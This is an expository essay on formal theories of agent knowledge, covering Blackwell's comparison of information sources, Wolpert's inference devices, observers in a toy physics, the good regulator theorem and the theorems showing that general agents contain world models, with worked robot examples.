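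The ranking doesn't measure how much better one source is than another. If the robot has to get the lamp off, and the lamp is on half the time, the 90 per cent cell raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 and the 70 per cent cell raises it to 0.7, which is half the improvement. But suppose instead that pressing gains 1 point if the lamp is on and loses 3 if it is off, while not pressing scores zero. With the 90 per cent cell, pressing when the cell reads 1 gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average. With the 70 per cent cell it loses 0.2, so the robot should never press, and having the cell doesn't improve its score.

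### Pairs that no goal-free ranking can order

Now suppose a robot's charger is equally likely to be in the left, middle or right room. A detector always shows correctly whether the charger is in the left room, but can't distinguish the middle room from the right one. A map shows the correct room nine times in ten, and when it's wrong, it is equally likely to show either of the other two rooms.

If the robot has enough power to enter only one room, the map gives it a 90 per cent chance of finding the charger. With the detector, it always succeeds when the charger is on the left and succeeds half the time otherwise, so its chance is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 67 per cent. If its job is instead to lock the left room unless the charger is there, it is right every time with the detector and (0.9 + 0.95 + 0.95)/3 ≈ 93 per cent of the time with the map. Neither source is better for every task, and neither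 is a garbling of the other.

The map shares more mutual information with the charger's location, 1.02 bits against 0.92. A single number can always rank the two, but no ranking is right for both jobs. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test based on uncertainty: the better source must reduce expected uncertainty at least as much by every measure in a wide class. Entropy is one of these measures, so providing at least as many bits is necessary but not sufficient for a source to be better at every job.

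*Deficiency* measures how badly one source fails to replace another. It is the largest error that remains, in any state, when we garble the first source to imitate the second as closely as possible. *On Experiments* (2025) shows how to calculate it by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Garbling the map can reproduce the detector with an error of about 0.095, but garbling the detector can reproduce the map only with an error of 0.425, because the detector doesn't distinguish the middle room from the right one. So for any task scored from 0 to 1, relying on the map instead of the detector lowers the score by at most about 0.095, while the opposite choice can lower it by up to 0.425. If we don't know what the robot will have to do, the map is probably the safer choice.

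These comparisons all assume an agent that makes the best possible use of each report. A cell that is wrong nine times in ten therefore ranks equal to one that is right nine times in ten, as it did under mutual information. Flint's camera is a problem here too, because any model that a computer builds from the camera's recordings alone is a garbling of them and can't rank above them. To rank the model higher, we would again have to limit the agent's methods, as Xu and colleagues do.

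If the imprint on the rock's surface correlates with human affairs at all, it would help an agent that could read it in some decision problem. So when we consider every task, the imprint ranks above no information. Flint wanted an objective difference between an ordinary rock and an inscribed artefact, and Blackwell's ranking is objective once we have chosen the possible states. But a rock with traces of the Earth's history and an artefact with a catalogue of distant stars would be incomparable, since each could guide decisions that the other couldn't.

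So we can rank some pairs without reference to any goal, but many remain unordered. We can order more pairs by restricting the tasks. If the charger robot does only the two jobs above, the map is better on average when the robot has to find the charger in more than two ninths of cases, and the detector is better when it has to do so less often. Someone has to specify how often the robot has to find the charger, or derive it from something like viability.

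## Agents that are part of the world they know about

Besides a task, most of these tests require a boundary between the agent and its environment, and a way to change one side while keeping the other fixed. Physics alone doesn't determine where that boundary lies, even for a robot in a room, where it seems obvious, because the robot and the room are made of the same kinds of atoms and obey the same laws. We also can't always vary the two sides independently, because some of the facts an agent might know are about itself.

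### Who draws the line

The measures of semantic information depend on a boundary, a timescale and a starting distribution, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave all three to the scientist. One of their examples, an artificial pancreas, shows how much the boundary can matter. The device measures the glucose in a person's blood and delivers insulin when the person needs it. If we count the device as part of the environment, the person's survival depends on information that the environment has about the person. If we count it as part of the person, that information stays inside the system. Either way, the glucose reading isn't information that the person has about their surroundings. If we take the device alone as the system, the reading is information about its environment, but it presumably has no viability value, because the device lasts about as long whatever the reading is.

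Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for agents by choosing the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that maximise semantic information. With the boundary and timescale fixed, this would mean finding the starting distribution that makes the system's information most valuable, which they describe as the one that the system is "best fit for". The more semantic information a system has, the more they would count it as an agent. They leave open which of their measures to maximise.

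We can find the best starting distribution by hand for their food-seeking agent, which starts in the middle of five places and knows where the food is. Let viability be the probability of survival, and let p₁ to p₅ be the probabilities of food in each place. Full scrambling then starves the agent with probability

p₁(1 − p₁ − p₂) + p₅(1 − p₄ − p₅)

This is 0.24 when all five places are equally likely. It is greatest, at 0.5, when the food is always at one of the two ends, with equal probability. So the search would return a world where food never appears in the middle three places, even if the agent has always lived where most of the food is. Maximising the amount of semantic information instead gives a world where food is equally likely at each end and in the exact middle. The agent then has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of semantic information, compared with 1 bit in the world that maximises value.

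Such a search would stop two scientists from getting different answers just because they started with different distributions. But they couldn't use it to find out what a bird knows about the forest it lives in, because that depends on the probabilities in that forest. They would also have to agree on a viability function and a measure. The theory also assumes that the boundary stays fixed, which makes it hard to apply to anything that grows.

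Flint wanted a definition that works for any region, however its boundary is drawn and whether or not it is an agent. Finding the boundaries that maximise semantic information would locate the agents, but it wouldn't determine whether a chart or a buried artefact contains knowledge.

Defining knowledge relative to an agent adds another boundary to draw. The comment *Could we try like an ‘agent relative’ definition of knowledge accumulation?* defines a chart's knowledge by what a navigator can do with it, then tries to restate the definition without the word "agent". The restatement refers to a feature of the system (such as the coastline), a region (such as the parchment), and an entity that behaves in some way, so someone has to pick out the entity as well as the region.

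### Knowing one's own action

Garrabrant defines an agent as knowing a fact if, for any two policies available to it, it can also adopt the policy of following the first if the fact is true and the second if it is false. When the agent is part of the world, its own action is a fact about the world, so we can ask whether the agent knows it.

Suppose "always press the switch" and "never press the switch" are both available policies for the lamp robot. If the robot knows its own action, it must also be able to follow any conditional policy that depends on that action. One such policy is to follow "never press" if it presses and "always press" if it doesn't. The robot can't follow this policy in any environment, because it would have to do the opposite of what it does, so the policy isn't available. The set of policies is therefore not closed, and the robot doesn't know its own action.

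The argument also works for an agent with more than two actions. We pick two of them, a and b, and consider the policy of doing b if the agent's action is a, and a if it is anything else. This is a case of the conflict between observing and controlling, applied to the agent's own action, which it controls most directly.

The conclusion may seem odd, because people usually know what they are about to do. A robot could also work out its decision, store the word "press" in memory and press a second later. Anyone who read the memory could predict the action, and the robot would know its action by the definitions based on correlation. Garrabrant's argument allows such a record, but shows that the robot can't use it in every possible way when making the choice it describes, since a robot that always did the opposite of what it had stored would make the record false. Garrabrant suspects that this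 is related to the meaning of "could". Perhaps an agent has several options only in the sense that it doesn't yet know which it will take.

The limit needn't apply to earlier actions. Suppose a robot moves twice, and we treat the robot at its second move as the agent and its first move as part of the environment. The agent can repeat or reverse the first move, so it can know what that move was. Whether an agent can know a fact about itself therefore depends partly on where we draw its boundary in time.

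An agent's knowledge of what it knows is also hard to represent, because there are far more possible states of knowledge than environments. In Garrabrant's framework, the set of policies available to an agent represents what it knows. The robot that sees a card numbered from 1 to 4 has 256 conceivable policies, and so 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, conceivable sets of policies. A fact that specified the robot's set exactly could have about 10⁷⁷ values, but the four environments can distinguish only four of them. Garrabrant thinks we would have to restrict the policies or the possible states of knowledge from the outset.

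### Knowledge as answering questions

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) starts from the whole universe and doesn't draw a boundary around the agent. Let U be a set of possible histories of the universe, each consistent with the laws of physics. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U. The *set-up function* X gives the question that the agent considers in each history u in U, along with the state of any apparatus it uses. The *conclusion function* Y gives the agent's answer, which is always yes or no.

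Now let Γ be a variable, such as the colour of the sky at noon. A device *infers* Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a set-up x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ

The definition covers observing, predicting, remembering and controlling. These differ mainly in when the agent answers and whether it influences Γ. The lamp robot infers the lamp's state if it can consider "Is the lamp on?" and "Is the lamp off?" and always answers each correctly.

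Inference is easier than knowing. A device could infer the sky's colour without ever saying what the colour is, if for each colour it had a set-up that occurred only when the sky was some other colour and always led it to answer no. Wolpert therefore adds two conditions. Let W be a set of histories, such as all those in which the lamp is on. A device *physically knows* that Γ = γ over W if we can match each possible value of Γ with a set-up so that:

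- whenever the device has the set-up for a value, in any history in U, it answers correctly whether Γ has that value;
- W includes histories with the set-up for γ, and the device answers yes in all of them;
- for every other value, W includes histories with that value's set-up, and the device answers no in all of them.

The first condition also applies outside W, because the agent can't tell in advance whether it is in W. Physical knowledge is therefore a demanding kind of performance profile. If the task is to answer questions about the lamp, the device must answer all of them correctly in every possible history. A robot whose memory cell is right nine times in ten has no physical knowledge of the lamp, and it had no knowledge of it under the computer scientists' definition either.

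An agent that controls the lamp can physically know, over the same W, both that the lamp is on and that it is off, because the agent can set itself up to make either answer true. If the lamp's state is the same throughout W, this can't happen, and whatever the agent knows about that state is true.

The computer scientists' definition implies that a rock on the moon could know whether the sun is shining on it, because the rock is warm in sunlight and cold in the dark. Wolpert wanted to exclude this case on the grounds that a rock can't answer questions.

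The formal definition doesn't seem to exclude the rock, though. Suppose the rock is warm exactly when it is in sunlight, and can lie with either of two faces up. Its set-up is the face that is up, with face A for "Am I in sunlight?" and face B for "Am I in the dark?" Its conclusion is yes if it is warm with face A up or cold with face B up, and no otherwise. These functions satisfy all three conditions, so the rock physically knows when it is in sunlight. The labels are contrived, but the definition allows them because a device can be any pair of functions as long as Y takes both values. Wolpert acknowledges that a device can count as inferring something even if it reaches the right answers by accident. Excluding the rock would require a further rule about which physical states count as asking and answering, and much of the distinction between agents and rocks would then depend on that rule.

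### Facts that a device can't infer

Wolpert proves that for every device there is some variable it can't infer. The proof uses the device's own conclusion as that variable. To infer it, the device would need a set-up for the question "Is your answer no?" in which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no. No history can meet that condition, but every set-up occurs in at least one history, so the device can't infer its own conclusion. Since physical knowledge requires inference, the device can't physically know its conclusion either.

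The proof assumes no laws of physics, so it holds even in a finite, deterministic universe, and for computers more powerful than any we know how to build. It contradicts Laplace's idea of an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present. Adding a second intellect to supply what the first can't know doesn't remove the limit, because the two together form another device that the proof applies to.

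A similar argument applies to two devices, Alice and Bob, whose set-ups are independent enough that every combination of them is possible. Suppose Alice is asked whether Bob is answering yes, and Bob is asked whether Alice is answering no. They can't both be right, because Alice is right only if their answers match and Bob is right only if they differ. So at least one of them never physically knows the other's answer. If Alice can infer Bob's answers, and their answers neither always match nor always differ, there are at least three different yes-or-no facts that Bob can't infer.

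These results concern guarantees, and they become much weaker if we allow errors. In one of Wolpert's examples, two devices infer each other almost perfectly because the conflicting pair of questions hardly ever comes up. Suppose instead that independent coin tosses decide which of its two questions each device gets. The questions then conflict half of the time, and exactly one device is right in each conflict. Suppose also that the first device is right in a share s of the conflicts, and that both devices are always right otherwise. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracies are s and 1 − s, so the product is at most 1/4. Wolpert proves that no other arrangement gives a higher product. When s = 1/2, both devices are still right 75 per cent of the time, which for many purposes would count as knowing a good deal about each other.

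This limit on what a device can infer applies only to facts that depend on the device's own answer. It doesn't prevent a robot from inferring the state of a lamp, or an astronomer from inferring the position of a planet, unless that state or position depends on the answer.

### Why knowing a fact doesn't bring its consequences

Wolpert's definition depends on how the device would answer in other histories. This lets it avoid the problem of logical omniscience, in which someone who learned the product of two huge primes would automatically know the primes.

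Wolpert's example is a thermometer that can test only whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees Celsius. When it is ten degrees, the thermometer outputs yes and physically knows the temperature. This implies that the temperature is above freezing, but the thermometer doesn't physically know that. To know it, the thermometer would need a set-up in which its output always correctly indicates whether the temperature is above freezing, including when it isn't ten degrees. It has no such set-up, because it outputs no at both five degrees and minus five. A person who saw the yes could work out that the temperature was above freezing, but Wolpert distinguishes the ability to reason to a conclusion from physical knowledge of it.

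Under this definition, a device can know that two facts are both true without knowing that the first is true. It may correctly answer in every history whether both are true, but be unable to answer questions about the first alone. This would be very strange in a person, but Wolpert accepts it. He regards physical knowledge as a strengthened form of inference and doesn't offer it as a definition of the everyday word. One possible repair is to require every "yes" to be correct in all histories, but allow some wrong answers of "no" outside W.

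The definition avoids logical omniscience because it treats knowing a consequence as a separate ability, which the device may lack. It would also apply to a device with unlimited computing power, whereas Xu and colleagues limit what an observer can compute. For the primes, their approach seems closer to the real difficulty, which is that factoring takes too long.

### What an observer can learn from inside

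Wolpert's limits hold under any laws of physics. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) instead chooses a simple physics and works out what observers can learn in it. Its world contains classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. The particles interact by reversible linear rules, like those for masses joined by springs, and a process may also discard part of a system.

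An observer in this world is a physical system with a *manifest variable*, the part of its state that serves as its record. This might be the positions of the observer's particles or its complete state. The observer also needs a *ready state*, which restricts the starting state of the system that will interact with the object. The object can start in any state. The observer learns something if the interaction leaves its record correlated with the state the object had before the interaction or the state it has afterward.

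A lamp and a memory cell show why the starting state matters. Suppose their interaction flips the cell if the lamp is on and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If the cell starts at 0, it ends at 1 when the lamp is on and at 0 when it is off, so it copies the lamp's state perfectly. But if the cell is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, it is equally likely to end at either, whether the lamp is on or off. No other reversible rule would help. The lamp and cell have four possible joint states, and a reversible rule only rearranges them, so if all four are equally likely at the start, they are equally likely at the end. Gonda and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their particles and point out that it holds in any physics with reversible laws.

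If the cell starts at 0 only nine times in ten, it ends up matching the lamp nine times in ten and shares 0.531 bits of information with it. The uncertainty about the cell's starting state was 0.469 bits, which is 0.531 bits below the one-bit maximum. A reversible rule acting on the lamp and cell alone preserves their total uncertainty, so the cell can't gain more information about the lamp's present state than that difference.

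The table gives the results for the toy world. "Half" means at most half of the variables, such as all the positions or all the momenta. The last column is for *repeatable* measurements, which would give the same result if another observer repeated them immediately afterwards.

| Fixed at the start | In the record | Learnable about the object before | Learnable about the object after | Learnable repeatably |
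|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | Everything | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Everything | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Everything | Half | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

An object's past state is easier to learn than its present state because an observer can swap states with the object. The observer then has exactly the state the object had, whatever state the observer started in. But the object now has the observer's old state, so the observer's record contains no information about the object's present state. To know that, the observer needs the same information to be in both itself and the object at once.

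An observer whose record covers only half of its own state can still learn everything about an object, provided the observer's starting state is completely fixed. This is possible because the observer can be larger than the object. If it has twice as many particles, half of its variables can hold the object's complete state, though not the observer's own.

Gonda and colleagues consider the fourth row their most important result. In this case, the record is the observer's complete state, and half of the observer's starting state is fixed. One interaction can give the record the object's whole earlier state, and another can give it the object's whole later state, but no repeatable measurement can give it more than half of the object's variables. The interaction that reveals the later state works by disturbing the object in a way that also affects the record, so a second observer would find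 something different. The limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the toy world is classical and deterministic.

No process in this world can turn an unrestricted starting state into a restricted one. In an earlier version of the theory, the observer first checked its own record and went ahead only if the record had the right value. Gonda and colleagues have dropped this check, partly because an interaction that depends on it may not be physically possible in their theory. Suitable starting states must therefore come from outside the theory. They suggest that our universe may have supplied them by starting with low entropy, and that living things can draw on a reliable source such as sunlight.

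They conclude that whatever an observer learns in this way is conditional on its having started in one of the states it assumes. The lamp and cell make this hard to dispute for knowledge of an object's present state. If the cell started at 1 instead of 0, its reading is wrong every time. A definition that required the reading to be right for every starting state of the cell would leave the robot with no knowledge of the lamp. We therefore have to restrict the agent's own starting states as well as its possible environments.

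Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer knows which starting states are possible and how the interaction works, but they don't require the observer's record to contain this knowledge. In a fully physical account, the knowledge would have to be stored somewhere. If another memory cell holds it, that cell must also have started in a suitable state, and a third cell that recorded the second's starting state would have the same problem. The robot eventually has to rely on a cell that did start at 0, whether or not anything in the robot records this.

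## What good performance proves about an agent's model of its environment

Someone who can't inspect a robot's memory will naturally conclude that it knows something about its surroundings if it keeps succeeding at tasks that should be hard without such knowledge. Several theorems are attempts to make this inference rigorous, and they differ a good deal in what they establish.

### Knowledge as what makes behaviour predictable

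The computer scientist Allen Newell based a definition of knowledge on this kind of inference in *The Knowledge Level* (1981). An observer assigns an agent some goals and knowledge, then predicts its behaviour using the single rule that the agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell defines knowledge as whatever the observer has to assign to make these predictions correct. If a chess player wants to win and knows that moving the queen gives checkmate, we can predict the move without asking how the player's brain or program works.

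Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from its circuits up to its program, and Newell placed knowledge one level above the program. At the lower levels we can point to a voltage or a string of symbols. Newell thought we can't point to knowledge in this way, because there is no limit to the facts about a chess position that might affect a good player's move. These include whether the queen can take the pawn, and whether it could if the bishop moved. A program's data structures, and the processes that work on them, together let it act as if it had all these facts, though it doesn't store them all.

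Under this definition, an agent's knowledge can be wrong. Newell noted that AI researchers treat all knowledge as liable to error, and that philosophers would call it belief. The definition also leaves much behaviour unexplained. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and she has to signal to her lover which one to open. We can know everything she knows and wants and still be unable to predict her signal.

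We also can't determine what an agent believes from its behaviour without knowing its goal. For example, a robot that presses a lamp's switch may want the lamp off and believe that it is on, or want it on and believe that it is off. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a way of behaving is deterministic exactly when it does better than every other way of behaving in some environment with some goal attached. So even the machine that always aims at position 3 is the best possible agent for some environment and goal. Good performance can therefore be evidence of knowledge only if we choose the goal independently of the behaviour.

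### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), does fix the goal in advance. They wanted to show that anyone designing a controller, such as one for the traffic around an airport, has to build a model first. They also thought neuroscientists could learn from the theorem what the brain must be doing as it keeps its owner alive.

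The system to be controlled produces events S with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds with events R, and together they determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z). According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given event in the same way, so its responses are given by a mapping h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because of this mapping.

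To see the proof, suppose a lamp is on half of the time, and a robot never presses the switch when the lamp is off but presses it 90 per cent of the time when it is on. The lamp ends up off in 95 per cent of cases, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.29 bits. If the robot pressed every time the lamp was on, the entropy would be zero. More generally, if a regulator's responses to the same event lead to two different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by shifting some probability from one response to the other. So all of an optimal regulator's responses to an event must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep one response to each event and drop the rest, which leaves a mapping from events to responses.

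The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby point out that some optimal regulators aren't models in their sense, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". The mapping h may also be trivial. Suppose a timer turns the lamp off whatever the robot does. The simplest optimal robot then never presses the switch, so h assigns the same response to both states of the lamp. By the theorem, this robot is a model of the lamp, although it shares no information with the lamp.

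Even when the mapping isn't constant, it is only a list of responses. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the thermostat as the standard example, with the outside temperature as the system. The mapping gives a heater setting for each outside temperature, but we couldn't use it to predict how fast the room would cool if the heater broke. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth writes that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any math paper, and that its claim is false if making a model means what people usually mean by it.

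The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to S in any way, which requires perfect access to the system's state. Such access is much of what an account of knowledge should explain. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that depend partly on chance, but a constant response can still be optimal there, for the same reason as with the timer.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

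*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve many different goals must contain a model of its environment. This result is much closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. AI researchers had long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs such a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at the world and reacting instead of building one.

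The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes one of at least two actions, and the environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The probabilities never change, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A *world model* is an approximation of these transition probabilities. Zhu (2026) lists several looser uses of the term in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* and remarks that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model.

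The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of these simple goals in a fixed order, and a *composite goal* is met by completing any one of several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest list.

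The agent is a deterministic policy that gives an action for every goal and every history. It has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n and from every starting state, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy for the maintenance robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem makes no other assumption about how the agent works or learned.

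### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a lamp has a worn switch. When the lamp is off, pressing the switch turns it on with probability p, and we want to find p by watching a robot. We give the robot a goal that depends on its first action and its next ten tries at turning on the lamp. If it first presses the switch once, at most k of the ten tries must succeed, not counting that first press. If it first waits, more than k must succeed. The robot can't influence how often the switch works, so its first action is in effect a bet on the number of successes.

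Betting on more than k successes is better when k is small, and betting on at most k is better when k is large. A perfect agent switches its bet as k passes the median number of successes. The table shows the case where p is 0.7.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Perfect agent bets on | Agent with δ = 0.5 may bet on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k | More than k |
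| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k | Either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k | At most k |

The perfect agent first bets on "at most k" when k is 7, so we estimate p as 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can make some bad bets, so it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. An observer can reconstruct all of the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices by repeating this for every state, action and result.

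Each try adds two steps to the goal, one for getting into position and pressing and one for the result. The opening action adds one more, so m tries need a depth of n = 2m + 1. The number of successes has a mean of mp and a standard deviation of √(mp(1 − p)). Using an inequality due to Chebyshev, Richens and colleagues show that the agent must switch within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. If we divide by m to get an estimate of the probability, and write P for the true value and P̂ for the estimate, the result is

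|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) and goals of depth 51, the error bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. This equals the standard deviation of the number of successes in 25 tries, 2.5, divided by 25. The actual error would be smaller, only 0.02, because a perfect agent would switch at 12 or 13.

### How good the model has to be

Less competent agents must have good models too, if they can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.75, an agent only needs to succeed a quarter as often as the best possible one. At depth 51 the bound on the error doubles to 0.2, but at depth 201 it is back to 0.1. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth grows.

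Good performance proves less about an agent's model of rare events. For a transition that happens once in a hundred times, the error bound for goals of depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the transition's probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the transition as impossible. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true probability, we would need goals of depth close to 20,000.

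The theorem implies that the agent's policy depends on the environment it is suited to. Suppose two worlds differ only in the switch, which works 30 per cent of the time in one and 70 per cent in the other. The right bet on 25 tries in the first world is "at most 12", which wins about 98 per cent of the time there but about 2 per cent of the time in the second. No single policy can do well in both, so an agent that does well in its own environment would show a large loss in the kidnapping test. It can't avoid the loss by learning quickly, because it has to bet with its first action.

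Older results in decision theory had a similar form but were weaker. They showed that an agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it were maximising some value according to some beliefs, but those beliefs could be entirely false. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent performs well, rather than that its choices are consistent. They add that if we assume only that the agent performs well by its own model's standards, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

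### Looking only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also consider goals of depth 1, which an agent has to achieve with its next step. They prove that even if the agent is perfect at every such goal, its choices put no limits on any single transition probability. To turn the lamp on at the next step, a robot needs to know only that pressing is more likely to work than waiting, so it makes the same choice whether pressing works 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent.

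The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then perfect for next-step goals, so any policy is compatible with any probability. But a perfect next-step agent's choices can still contain information about its environment. If it presses the switch to turn the lamp on, pressing must be at least as likely to work as waiting. The agent's policy contains comparisons like this but no probabilities, and the comparisons may be all the knowledge a simple animal or a thermostat needs.

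### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, then tested them with either-or goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest goal depth the agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4 per cent.

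The agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of up to depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of up to depth 200. For those trained on only 500 steps, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, which never fell below 0.155, presumably because the procedure was already recovering the agents' own models accurately, including their mistakes.

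The researchers built the agents to learn transition probabilities and plan with them, so the agents did have models, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an observer can extract a model from an agent that has one, even when the agent is far from perfect. It doesn't test the more surprising implication, that an agent built without a model must have acquired one anyway, so the theorem is the only support for that.

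### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts at random can win half of its bets by tossing a coin each time. Even the best possible agent wins at most twice as often, so the coin-tossing agent has a failure rate of 0.5 without knowing anything about the switch. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that meets this requirement has to favour the better bet whenever one is clearly better, and an observer can still find where its preference changes. The guarantee is somewhat weaker. For a perfect agent, 25 tries and a probability of 0.5, the error bound is 0.18 instead of 0.1.

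The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually get into position and press the switch as many times as the goal requires, and no other method has a better chance of success. The agent only has to get its opening bet right. Cifuentes points out that it can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so.

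This result depends on defining the goals by the real state of the environment. If we define them by what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to the agent, it can perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if the agent had to act quickly, because random wandering would no longer be good enough.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal of at most 12 successes in 25 tries, written out in full, is a choice between almost 17 million sequences of successes and failures. We can instead offer the robot just two sequences, such as the switch working three times in a row and the switch failing once. If p is 0.7, their chances are 0.343 and 0.3, so a perfect agent bets on the three successes. If we replace the three successes with four, it bets on the failure, because 0.7⁴ is only 0.24. From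 these two choices alone, we can work out that p is between 0.68 and 0.73.

### Coping with a changed environment

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a model of which things in the environment affect which others. Richens and colleagues combine this theorem with the result about achieving many goals in one environment, and conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one.

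Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together when a robot presses a switch. The lamp's light might trigger the buzzer, or the buzzer's current might power the lamp. As long as nothing changes, the transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and so is the best way to achieve any goal. But if someone removes the bulb, the buzzer stops sounding in the first case but not in the second. A robot whose goal is to keep the buzzer sounding needs to know which case it is in.

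### Beliefs that an observer attributes

None of these theorems explains what it would mean for an agent to believe something about the current state of its environment. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) address this question in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, and like Newell, they make the observer essential to their answer.

Their agent is a machine whose internal state determines its action and changes in response to its sensors, and everything is deterministic. An observer chooses a *good set* G, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* R inside G that contains at least one combination and that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the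 states

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new beliefs allow every state of the environment that the old beliefs left possible. They may also allow others, which amounts to forgetting. The paper also proves the converse, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment and believing that its goal is met.

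Suppose a boiler is filling at one tick of a clock and full at the next. If nobody presses a button while it is full, it overflows permanently. Pressing the button while it is filling does no harm. One robot has an internal state that alternates between 0 and 1, and it presses the button only in state 1. If it starts in state 0 with the boiler filling, it is in state 1 exactly when the boiler is full, so we can interpret state 1 as the belief that the boiler is full. Another robot has a single internal state and presses the button at every tick. It is equally successful, and by the theorem it also has a belief, but at every tick that belief is only that the boiler is either filling or full.

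Virgo and colleagues call models like the second robot's *trivial*. Their example is a doorstop, which keeps a door open without changing state. The theorem lets us interpret it as having a model of a very complicated environment, but its supposed beliefs never change. They contrast it with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects one by one. Trivial models explain why researchers could build so many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. The kidnapping test also distinguishes the two boiler robots, since only the alternating one fails if we move it to a boiler that is out of step with it.

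A robot's behaviour limits which beliefs we can attribute to it in this way. A robot that never presses the button has no regulating set, so we can't interpret it as keeping the boiler safe. But there is generally more than one valid interpretation. Suppose the boiler might be red or green, and its colour never changes. If we choose a regulating set that includes boilers of both colours, we interpret the robot as having no belief about the colour. If we include only red ones, we interpret it as certain that the boiler is red. Both choices satisfy the theorem, and nothing in the robot favours either.

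Virgo and colleagues hold that asking which interpretation is correct makes sense only by reference to something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions. They suggest that we might remove the dependence on an observer by studying every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, or by scoring the choices numerically. In the boiler example, a natural choice would be the largest regulating set, which attributes no more certainty to the robot than it needs. That would settle the colour, but we would still have to choose the goal.

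### Laws, present facts and use

The world-model theorems are the strongest of these results, but they mainly concern the laws of an environment rather than its current state. In the original version, the agent is shown the current state at every step, so it never has to remember it or work it out. The distinction is even clearer in Cifuentes's version, where an agent can have an accurate model of the probabilities and no idea of its own position. For a satellite tracker, a theorem of this kind would concern how satellites move and how often a transmission gets through, but it wouldn't imply that the tracker knows where the satellite it is tracking is now.

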